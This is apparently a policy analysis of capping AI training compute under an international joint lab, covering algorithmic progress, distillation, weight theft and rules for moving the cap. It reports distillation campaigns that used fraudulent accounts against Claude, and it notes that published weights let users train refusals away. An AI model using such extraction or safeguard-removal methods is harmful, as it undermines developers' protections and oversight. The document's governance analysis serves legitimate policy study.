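Ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays the same, and ten times as fast if compute grows in proportion. METR attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues the share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have had good reason to add.

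Faster research shortens the catch-up time in proportion. If methods would otherwise improve threefold a year, making research 3.5 times as fast cuts the wait for a 100-fold gain from 4.2 years to 1.2. This assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find, but they probably would.

It also assumes that the ideas work below the cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve a model only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. AI researchers could then invent methods that benefited only the joint lab. Past improvements in data are a reason to doubt that the real situation is so extreme. Patel and Han relay Greenblatt's observation that many of these improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error, and they reduced the compute needed 12-fold even for very small models.

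### Limiting algorithmic research

The authority could respond to better methods by lowering the cap, or try to stop people from finding them. *A Narrow Path*, MacAskill's draft treaty and the agreement by Scher and colleagues would all restrict some AI research. A thorough ban would have to cover research on more efficient training, on ways to spread a training run across many sites or ordinary computers, and on new kinds of AI. The rules could prohibit the most dangerous work and require researchers to report the rest, but somebody would have to keep revising which work was prohibited.

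Small experiments would be very hard to police. One H100 could complete the largest training run in Patel and Han's study in about seven hours. Much of the gain they found came from choosing better text, and companies have ordinary reasons to filter their data. An inspector who found a new filtering program could not easily tell whether it was meant to make a chatbot more polite or more capable.

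The United States has tried to control dangerous ideas before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979 the government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Readers still lacked the plutonium to build a bomb, whereas a capped developer that read about a better training method would already own the chips to use it.

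Research that needs large experiments is easier to control, because inspectors can see the computers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it also produces most of the progress. Among the improvements they tested, those that work equally well at every scale added up to less than a tenfold gain. If so, a regime could tolerate a good deal of secret small-scale research, provided it stopped anyone from testing new methods on thousands of chips.

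Tadepalli favours rules that restrict research compute. By the same rough equation, cutting research compute to a tenth while keeping the same labour would slow progress to about a third of its speed, turning a wait of 4.2 years into almost 12. AI systems need chips too, so if they did all the work, the cut would also reduce labour to a tenth, and the wait would be 42 years. These figures extrapolate a long way from a simple equation, but they suggest that limits on chips become more effective as AI takes over research.

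Experiments are hard to restrict because a company can run them at night on the same chips that serve customers in the morning. Inspectors would have to monitor what the chips were doing, or the authority would have to limit the total number of chips. A limit would be simpler to enforce but would also shrink the ordinary AI business that the lower tier exists to protect.

Inspectors could look for signs of forbidden research in the models themselves. If a company's new model reached a lower loss than its last one with the same training compute, the company must have found a better method or better data. But a developer could hide the improvement by making the loss look worse. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. The check would also miss improvements in post-training.

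A ban would also need a rule for the joint lab. If the lab's scientists had to stop improving their methods, the lab would lose some of its ability to stay ahead of a secret project. If they could continue, they would find ways to do more with the same amount of compute, and these would also work with the compute that capped developers are allowed. The ban would then depend on keeping those methods inside the lab.

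## How the joint lab's models and knowledge reach capped developers

States would accept a cap mainly in return for what the joint lab produces, such as new medicines or the use of better models. But almost anything useful that leaves the lab can also help capped developers build stronger systems. In the Forethought note, MacAskill still wants countries outside the project to benefit from it, partly because they would otherwise have more reason to steal its weights or race against it.

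### Access to the models

The lab could keep a model in its own data centres and let customers send it questions over the internet. They would be able to use the model without having its weights, and the lab could refuse dangerous requests or cut a customer off. MacAskill proposes selling cheap, restricted access of this kind to non-members in good standing.

Customers with access to the joint lab's model can use it immediately, without training a model themselves. The cap limits only the models people may build, so someone who used the joint lab's model to design a toxin would not violate the cap. Only the model's refusals and the lab's monitoring could prevent this.

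Capped developers could also use the model as a programmer and researcher, which would speed up their own search for better methods. The lab could refuse to help with AI research, but it would have to tell such research apart from ordinary programming.

Selling access also makes the lab harder to guard. Hausenloy and colleagues propose keeping sensitive systems off the internet, which is impossible for a model that answers the public. The lab would probably have to serve weaker models from separate data centres and keep its best ones inside the lab.

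### Distillation

Every answer the joint lab sells could become training material. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model. A developer can have it write new training examples, set out its reasoning for use as training data, remove errors from existing data, or grade the attempts of a model that is learning by trial and error. A rule that banned only training on the joint lab's text would not cover the last two.

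How much a student model learns depends on what it sees. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small model, with 3 billion weights, on school mathematics problems. The model solved 3 per cent of the test problems after seeing only questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after seeing full solutions written by commercial models. On a harder test, the full solutions raised its score only from 11 per cent to between 12 and 16. It learned less from summaries of the reasoning than from the full version, so a joint lab could slow distillation by hiding its models' reasoning, though this would make the answers harder for customers to check.

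Distillation, in which one model learns from another, transfers narrow skills more easily than broad knowledge. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with several smaller models distilled from it. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 84 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 97 for R1. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34 per cent, compared with 72 for R1 and 25 for guessing. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and that the saving can be much larger for a narrow skill.

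With a fivefold saving, the catch-up formula implies that capped developers would reach any given level about eight months sooner if methods improve tenfold a year, and about 18 months sooner if they improve threefold. The joint lab would keep most of its advantage, since a 250-fold lead would shrink only to fiftyfold. But suppose a student model could learn one dangerous skill with a hundredth of the compute. In the earlier example, where the danger lies 100 times above the cap, capped developers could then have that skill as soon as they had distilled the first joint lab model that had it.

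Collecting the data need not take long. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens. A thousand simultaneous conversations, each producing 50 tokens a second, would yield that much in about 22 hours.

A distilled model still needs reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a model in reinforcement learning must learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher whose own company distils other firms' models, likewise treats the copied data as mostly a starting point. If the cap counted the compute used for a model's own attempts, it would limit how far a distilled model could improve, though perhaps not by much. The distilled model in the earlier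 example used only a twentieth of the cap, which left the rest for reinforcement learning.

### What Chinese developers got from American models

Chinese AI companies are in roughly the position of capped developers. American export controls limit their supply of advanced chips, while American firms sell access to stronger models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with the company's model, Claude. When Anthropic released a new version, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

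The American security advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of distillation and calls it the core of their development strategy. Parts of the advisory are muddled. For example, it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

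Chinese developers train on American models' output. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that describe the practice. Individual accusations are harder to settle. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Claude data, but an earlier article, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), reported that researchers saw no evidence for such claims and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

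Nobody knows how much the companies gained from distillation. CNAS explains that finding out would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doubts that distillation was crucial to their success.

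The timing gives his doubts some support. SCSP reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so most of the catching up seems to have happened before the distillation they describe.

Chip limits still slow developers who distil. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that tighter blocks on distillation are also delaying Chinese models, but the blocks coincided with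 new chip rules, so their separate effect is hard to judge.

A joint lab could watch its customers more closely than American companies can if it sold directly to customers whose identity it had checked, because it would see every request. American companies sell their models through several cloud providers and resellers, and CNAS found that none of them sees a whole distillation campaign. The joint lab would have less control over what customers did with the answers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct attacks. Once one capped developer had distilled the lab's model, others could distil that developer's model.

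The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is risky for an international body because a hospital it wrongly suspected would get worse medical advice without knowing it.

### Published findings

A published method is available to everyone at once, and a capped developer could have a model that uses it after one more training run, which Epoch AI assumes might take three months. Even safety research can spread capabilities this way. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to rely less on large neural networks that nobody understands, for instance by getting the same capability from smaller ones. They warn that if the lab released such techniques, other people could use them to make the largest existing models much more capable.

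By MAGIC's own figures, GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as the cap allows, and the joint lab's first task would be to build an equally capable model that it could prove safe. If the lab did this with a twentieth of the compute and published the method, any capped developer could legally build a model as capable as GPT-4, with no obligation to keep the parts that made the lab's model safe.

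Hausenloy and colleagues propose that the lab vet its research thoroughly before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. They admit that centralising and suppressing safety research could make it less efficient. Suppressing it would also deprive capped developers of safety methods just as their own models approached a dangerous level. The lab could publish some work at less risk, such as a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, because the test is little help in training a stronger model.

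### Staff who leave

People who leave the lab know what works and what doesn't, so they could spare capped developers many failed experiments. Competitors copy quickly even without such help. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

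MAGIC's scientists would sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and would also agree not to work on similar projects after they left. These agreements would work best in countries that wanted to enforce them. The lab would employ people from many countries, and a government that hoped to learn its methods would be unlikely to prosecute its own returning scientists. MAGIC also plans to compartmentalize its work, which would probably help more.

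Hausenloy and colleagues are encouraged by the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and kept its purpose secret from the public. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

Good jobs may be the most practical way to keep researchers from taking the joint lab's knowledge to capped developers. Researchers also move towards the organisations with the most compute, as Epoch AI points out, and the joint lab would have more than anyone. It could pay those who did leave to work on something else for a few years, as the United States and other governments did with Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

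### Contractors with capped businesses

MacAskill's project would contract its development work to existing AI companies. Under his draft treaty, the project owns the resulting models and intellectual property. Members choose the contractor by a two-thirds vote, and need another two-thirds vote to let a private company have the intellectual property and sell products based on it. The draft does not require the contractor to give up its own AI business below the cap.

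Ownership would protect the project's files better than its knowledge. If the contractor's engineers learned from an expensive experiment that a promising method fails at large scale, they would still know this when they advised colleagues on the company's own models. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, so a contractor that already knew the results could save much of the compute its competitors had to use. It would probably dominate the lower tier, and its capped models would be the first to reach a dangerous level.

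The joint lab might suffer too. The project would own whatever the contractor discovered there, so the contractor would have a reason to make its best discoveries in its own business first. The contractor might also steer the project towards research that helped its commercial products.

A contractor that works for the joint lab and also builds its own capped models could put the two businesses in separate buildings, with different staff and computers, and make engineers wait before moving between them, though the same executives and shareholders would still profit from both. Inspectors could check whether the contractor's capped models were unusually good for their compute, but by then the knowledge would already have reached the capped business.

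One firm could therefore serve both tiers only if the regime could tolerate some leakage. MacAskill mainly wants the project to have a long enough lead to pause for a few months at a time, and its much larger training runs would preserve most of that lead even if its contractor knew every method. A regime meant to keep a dangerous capability out of the lower tier should make the contractor leave that tier. The company would want substantial compensation for its lost business, and customers would lose one of the strongest competitors below the cap. Compensating the company with intellectual property, as the draft would allow, would defeat the purpose of making it leave.

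### Theft of the weights

A thief who copied the weights would get the whole model at once, without the losses of distillation. The lab could not cut off the thief's access as it can a customer's. The thief could also train the model further, starting from a level that no capped developer may reach. Stolen training methods would be less useful at first, since using them takes a training run, but they would improve every later model the thief trained.

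MacAskill's draft requires models that nobody can steal "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks". Private companies may not be able to meet that standard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing theft by determined states may be impossible without government help.

Governments would help guard a joint lab, but they might also want to steal from it. MacAskill thinks a monopoly would make model weights easier to secure, but that involving more countries could make this harder. His plan to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders would protect stored copies well. It would protect a model in daily use less well, because the lab's computers must be able to read the weights. Belfield's partnership would give copies to licensed organisations, each of which would need the same protection.

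Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a centralised project plan in detail how it would respond if its model weights were stolen. The lab could also limit the damage by storing its most dangerous models offline, or by not training them until it needed them.

### Three sharing policies

The lab could release only finished products, sell restricted access to its models, or publish its research openly.

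| Policy | Benefit delivered | Joint lab's lead lost | Danger of capped developers gaining a forbidden capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products only | Medicines, scientific results and repaired software, chosen by the lab | Almost none | Low, if the lab checks each product |
| Restricted model access | Help with almost any task, as good as the model on offer | Perhaps several-fold | High for narrow skills, within weeks or months |
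| Open publication | Anyone can use, check and improve the lab's methods | Its advantage in methods, but not in compute | High, after about one training run, and irreversible |

If open publication included the weights, the lab would lose its whole lead until it trained a better model.

Members would pay for restricted access to the joint lab's model only if the model was better than those they could buy from capped developers, but capped developers would want to distil it for the same reason. If the lab offered a weaker model to prevent this, access would be less valuable. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to fully block distillation while companies sell direct access to their models. He suggests they could sell only their own finished applications instead, but he doesn't expect any leading company to do so soon.

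Finished products largely avoid this problem. A new antibiotic can be worth billions of dollars, but a competitor would learn almost nothing about training AI from its formula. MAGIC would start with such products, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that sharing scientific results with one more country costs little or nothing. But the lab's staff would choose which problems to work on, and new drugs would do little for a country that wanted AI for its schools or tax office. The lab could meet some of that demand by selling access to older models, once it had tested them for dangerous skills and built defences against any it found.

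## Setting, raising and lowering the cap

A treaty needs an initial cap and a rule for changing it. The rule will probably matter more after a few years, but the initial cap determines how much of today's industry would exceed it on the first day. That share has changed a great deal since the first proposals appeared.

### What each level would exclude today

Anthropic disclosed in early December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 was an exception at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that a larger model, whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

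| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 10²⁴ cap | Multiple of a 10²⁷ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 0.004 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 × 10²⁵ | 40 | 0.04 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Up to 10²⁶ | Up to 100 | Up to 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (a guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 300 | 0.3 |
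| Anthropic's next large model (a guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 1,500 | 1.5 |

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in both MAGIC and the MIRI agreement, would have ruled out every model in the table except GPT-3. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would still circulate, because anyone can download their weights. When Scher and colleagues chose this level in 2025, they noted that many near-frontier models were only slightly above it. Some of Anthropic's models may now be a hundred or more times above it, so companies would have to cut training compute much further to meet the same cap.

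MacAskill's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed every released model in the table. If Nesov is right, it would first affect Anthropic in 2027. That makes the cap much easier to accept, but it may already be too high for its purpose, which is to stop outsiders from building AI that can automate AI research. METR already credits AI with most of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. If the models that did this work were no larger than Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0, they took less than a third of the compute the cap allows.

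backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. By his estimate, the newest methods give a threefold gain, so a developer using them would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Fable 5.0. A cap of 10²⁴ would keep such a model out of the lower tier for another four years or so if methods went on improving threefold a year. A cap of 10²⁷ would allow it immediately.

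The later a cap takes effect, the more disruptive and less protective a given FLOP limit becomes. MAGIC and the MIRI agreement both set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, but they appeared about two years apart. If effective compute per FLOP triples each year, the later cap allows nearly ten times as much effective compute. Matching MAGIC's original limit on effective compute would now require a cap of 3 × 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

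Delay also gives the authority more to control. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues point out that if somebody has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control how people run models as well as limit training, which takes more invasive measures.

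### Rules for moving it

The most detailed rule, from davidad, would set two thresholds for training runs. Runs above the lower one would need inspectors present, and runs above the upper one would be illegal by default. Both thresholds would rise very slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that might follow if a long pause ended all at once.

If somebody discovered a more efficient way to train models, a neutral international board of experts could vote to lower both thresholds through a very fast but formal procedure. To grant an exception to the upper threshold, a supermajority of the board would have to find the developer's safety case convincing, and the representatives of all the treaty's parties would have to agree. One country could therefore block an exception, but apparently not a cut.

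Cutting the cap quickly makes sense after a breakthrough like the transformer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it alone reduced the compute needed for a given result 7.2-fold, about two years of ordinary progress. But if the board met only after discoveries of that size, it might rarely meet, because many improvements are small and companies keep their best ones secret. The board would do better to estimate the total efficiency gain at regular intervals.

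The other proposals give less detail. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's threshold over time as advanced models became smaller and cheaper to build, but they do not say how fast or who would decide. In the appendixes to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, an international agency agrees limits with the signatories, which then write them into law. The agency may lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them given sufficient evidence that this is safe, such as "provable safety guarantees". Nobody can give such guarantees for today's large neural networks, so for the foreseeable future Aguirre's limits could only stay the same or fall.

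MacAskill's draft treaty, in the Forethought note, leaves it to the project to change the cap as it learns more about AI capabilities and as algorithms become more efficient. The draft includes no schedule for these changes and doesn't specify what evidence the project needs to make them.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The main test at the first threshold would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI did not say where that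 threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Altman and Brockman want a limit even for AI that shares human goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is a good reason to set the limit by comparing AI with people instead of using a fixed number. But people become more capable partly by using AI. If a scientist working with an AI assistant counts as a more capable human, each better assistant would justify a higher limit on the next one. The rule would have to specify whether it means people with or without AI help.

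A two-tier regime could apply OpenAI's approach to the joint lab, which also needs a reason to stop, and hold capped developers to a separate, much lower limit.

### A falling cap and a rising one

Scher and colleagues use a rate of threefold a year for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, the authority has to divide the cap by three every year to hold effective compute constant. The table compares this with a cap that doubles every year. Both caps start at 10²⁷ FLOP, and effective compute is in FLOP of the starting year.

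| | Falling cap | Effective compute | Doubling cap | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁷ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

After three years, the falling cap is slightly below the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A developer could reach it in a month with about 37,000 H100s, whereas the original cap took a million. Many more organisations can afford 37,000 chips, so the authority would have more developers to watch, even though none of them could build anything stronger than before.

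The same arithmetic applies to the minimum size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor. Scher and colleagues set this threshold at 16 H100s and warn that it would also have to fall threefold a year if research continued, reaching less than one H100 after three years. They doubt anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

A cap that doubles every year rises by 0.19 per cent a day, which seems to fit davidad's slight increase. Effective compute, however, grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years, with a factor of eight coming from the higher cap and 27 from better methods. To keep capped developers where they started, davidad's board would have to vote every year for cuts that together offset this sixfold growth.

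A cap that doubled every year would still preserve the joint lab's lead. If the lab's training compute grew fivefold a year, its lead over capped developers would grow 2.5-fold a year. But capped developers would reach any fixed danger level above the cap sooner. They would reach a level 100 times above the original cap in about two and a half years, compared with a little over four if the cap never moved.

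These schedules depend on the threefold estimate, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the authority divides the cap by three every year but methods improve tenfold, Epoch AI's best guess. Effective compute in the lower tier then grows 37-fold in three years. If methods only double each year, effective compute falls by 70 per cent over the same period, and the authority bans models that were legal and harmless at the start. The authority would therefore have to keep measuring efficiency and correcting the schedule. At threefold growth, each year of delay in the measurements would leave the cap too high by a further factor of three.

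### Who would gain from moving it

The joint lab's owners may gain from a low cap. In MacAskill's design, members share the project's profits, some of which come from selling access to its models. Capped developers sell competing products, and lowering the cap makes those products worse. A small founding member with no frontier company, such as New Zealand, could collect its share of the profits while giving up very little.

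National laboratories and private developers would gain from a high cap, as would armed forces that wanted to build their own systems without an international body's permission. How much a country gained would depend on its supply of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A cap just above what Chinese developers have the computing power to build would barely restrict China but would heavily restrict American companies. China might support a cap like that, but would be unlikely to support a lower one unless it had a real share in the joint lab.

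The United States would have conflicting interests in where the cap is set. It would own 52 per cent of MacAskill's project, but it also has the companies with most to lose from a low cap. Their lobbying might stop an American government from using the cap to protect the project's profits, but it might equally stop the government from lowering a cap that had become dangerous. Supporters of a lower or a higher cap could each give safety reasons, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether those were the real reasons.

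The companies now proposing limits have interests too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He runs Anthropic, which has some of the best models, and a speed limit on everyone would tend to keep the leaders in front. He also thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and he wants to keep export controls on chips for China. His proposal could still be right. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called "a real competitive cost". A company in that position has good reason to want a rule that also binds its competitors.

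### Whether the United States could move the cap alone

Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could probably raise or lower the cap with its own 52 per cent of the vote. The organisation sets the cap, and changing it is not among the major decisions that need a two-thirds majority.

The American veto-proof majority is the most natural reading, although MacAskill may not have intended it. The list begins with the word "include", so it may be incomplete. The 10²⁷ FLOP figure is also in the treaty, so changing it looks like an amendment, which is a major decision. But the draft explicitly lets the organisation vary the number, which would be pointless if each change needed an amendment. The list also includes enforcing the organisation's agreements, but enforcing a limit is different from choosing one.

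The power would have some limits. The draft repeats the 10²⁷ threshold in its conditions for non-members in good standing, but doesn't say that the threshold can change there. If the United States cut the cap to 10²⁶, a non-member could argue that it was still entitled to train with ten times as much compute as a member. Declaring that a country had lost its good standing would also take two-thirds of the vote.

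The joint lab's own safety rules would be harder to change than the cap on other developers. The draft requires the lab to follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties safety measures to a model's capabilities and needs approval by two-thirds of the vote. The United States, which would own most of the lab, could change the cap without other countries' support but would need at least some of their votes to change the lab's policy.

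MacAskill could fix this by adding the cap to the list of major decisions, but a deadlock would then favor those who want a higher cap. If a third of the votes can block any change, a group that wants a higher cap only has to block every cut, because effective compute triples each year while the number in the treaty stays the same.

A treaty could reverse this by making the cap fall automatically unless two-thirds of the vote opposed it. Countries that wanted a low cap would then benefit from deadlock, and they might let the cap fall much further than safety required. For a regime that aims to keep a dangerous capability out of the lower tier, setting the cap too low is a less serious mistake than setting it too high, because the authority can raise the cap later but can't remove knowledge of how to build a weapon once people have it.

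An independent board would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it. davidad wants the inspectors who watch training runs to have experience of frontier AI but no past or present conflict of interest involving the developer they inspect. Board members would need similar qualifications, but most people who know the frontier well have worked for one of a handful of companies. The board would also depend on the joint lab for evidence, because only the lab could legally build models above the cap. Amodei has proposed evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. If such evaluators worked in the joint lab and reported directly to the board, the lab's owners could not choose which results the board saw.

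### What should justify a rise

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending their proposed halt, including strong controls on misuse and the spread of models, and a consensus that alignment methods work. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. These conditions suit a decision to let the world build superintelligence, but a two-tier authority will usually decide smaller questions, such as whether capped developers may train with twice as much compute as last year.

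Before raising the cap, the body that sets it could study models that the joint lab had already built at the proposed level. It could also refuse to raise the cap to any level that the lab had not reached and tested for, say, a year.

The lab would have to test models well above the new cap, because methods keep improving after the cap is raised. Suppose the authority reviews the cap once a year and wants to raise it from 10²⁷ to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If methods improve threefold by the next review, capped developers would then have 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured in today's terms. The authority should therefore ask for results from a model at least that strong.

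The authority should also test the joint lab's model without its safeguards. If the lab shows that its monitoring works and that its model reliably refuses to help with weapons, that is good evidence that the lab can handle the model, which is roughly what OpenAI asks a company to show about itself. It is much weaker evidence that dozens of capped developers could handle a similar model, because some will be careless and some will publish their weights, which lets users train the refusals away. For the lower tier, the authority needs evidence that the model is not very dangerous even when handled carelessly, or that society has defences ready, such as vaccines or repaired software.

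Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so it could provide a useful warning. If capped developers' losses were falling faster than assumed when the schedule was set, the authority should at least postpone a planned rise in the cap.

davidad proposes raising the cap daily on a fixed schedule, which would not depend on any of this evidence. This gives companies predictability and avoids shocks, but it puts the burden on whoever wants to stop the rise. A compromise would be to publish the schedule but follow it only while the tests on the joint lab's models show no problems.

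### Models trained before a cut

Every cut leaves some models above the new cap. What should happen to them depends on why the authority lowered it.

If the authority lowers the cap only to keep up with better training methods, old models can usually stay in use. The MIRI agreement takes this approach to existing AI. Suppose a company trained a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year of the falling schedule. Three years later, that is 24 times the legal limit, but a competitor training at the new limit, with methods 27 times as efficient, would get a slightly stronger model. Destroying the old model would waste what may have been a billion-dollar investment without making anyone safer.

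The exception is a model that a company finishes just before a large cut. If the cap falls threefold once a year, a company could finish a run at the full 10²⁷ FLOP on the last legal day, using methods that had improved for almost a year. Its competitors could not legally match that model for about a year. Every company would therefore rush to finish its largest runs before the deadline, and the regime should prevent that kind of rush.

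Lowering the cap by 0.3 per cent a day would have the same effect over a year without creating a deadline. It would complicate planning a little, because the cap would fall by about a quarter during a 90-day training run. The treaty would have to specify whether the cap on the first or last day of a run applies. Using the first day is fairer to developers, provided they register the size of the run in advance and can't extend it later.

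A company allowed to keep an old model might still be unable to update it. Under davidad's rules for counting compute, any further training would produce a new model that was already over the cap, so the developer couldn't retrain the old one even to fix a security flaw. The treaty could allow small updates to old models, with a strict limit on the extra compute so that developers couldn't use them to get around the cap.

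Old models are a much bigger problem if the authority lowers the cap because it has discovered that the danger begins at a lower level than previously thought. Existing models above the new cap would then be dangerous, and letting people keep them would defeat the purpose of lowering it. Aguirre's standards prohibit both training and using a model above the limit until countries agree to lift the limit. Read literally, they would make a model illegal to run on the day the agency lowered the limit below it, even if thousands of businesses depended on it.

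A less abrupt solution would be for the joint lab to take over such models, pay their developers, and offer customers restricted access until they found a replacement. But this would bring back the conflict of interest in a worse form, since the lab's owners could vote to lower the cap and then acquire their competitors' best products. An independent body would have to decide both how far to lower the cap and how much to pay for the models.

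None of this would work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a file that people have already copied. An authority that expects to lower the cap therefore has a reason to restrict the release of weights for models well below the cap.

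## Detecting and answering a breach of the cap

A ban on large computing clusters is fairly easy to police because an inspector who finds 100,000 AI chips in one building has found a violation, whatever the chips are for. Under a two-tier regime, capped developers would lawfully own that many chips or more to run their models for customers, and the same chips can train a model above the cap. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were calculating, and keep checking, since a company could change their use overnight.

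The MIRI agreement also lets people keep their chips, but its inspectors have a simpler job. They first check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones, and any large training run is illegal. Under a cap as high as MacAskill's, inspectors would see huge training runs all the time and would have to measure each one to know whether it was legal.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the rules needs to build a system above the cap. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where the 2015 agreement with Iran tried to keep that country about a year away from the material for a bomb. For AI, a rough figure comes from turning round the earlier formula for training compute:

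breakout time = cap ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

An H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes 289 days on 100,000 chips and 29 days on a million.

| H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to perform 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
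| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 29 days |

These figures leave out the time needed to prepare the data, connect the chips and recover from failures. But a developer that already had a legal model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP could pass the cap by training it for three more days on a million chips. The resulting model would be hardly more dangerous than a legal one, so the authority should also ask how long a developer would need to go well beyond the cap. Reaching 10²⁸ FLOP with a million chips takes 289 days.

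Better methods shorten these times. If efficiency triples every year and the authority lowers the cap to match, the 289 days become 96 after one year and 32 after two, even without more chips.

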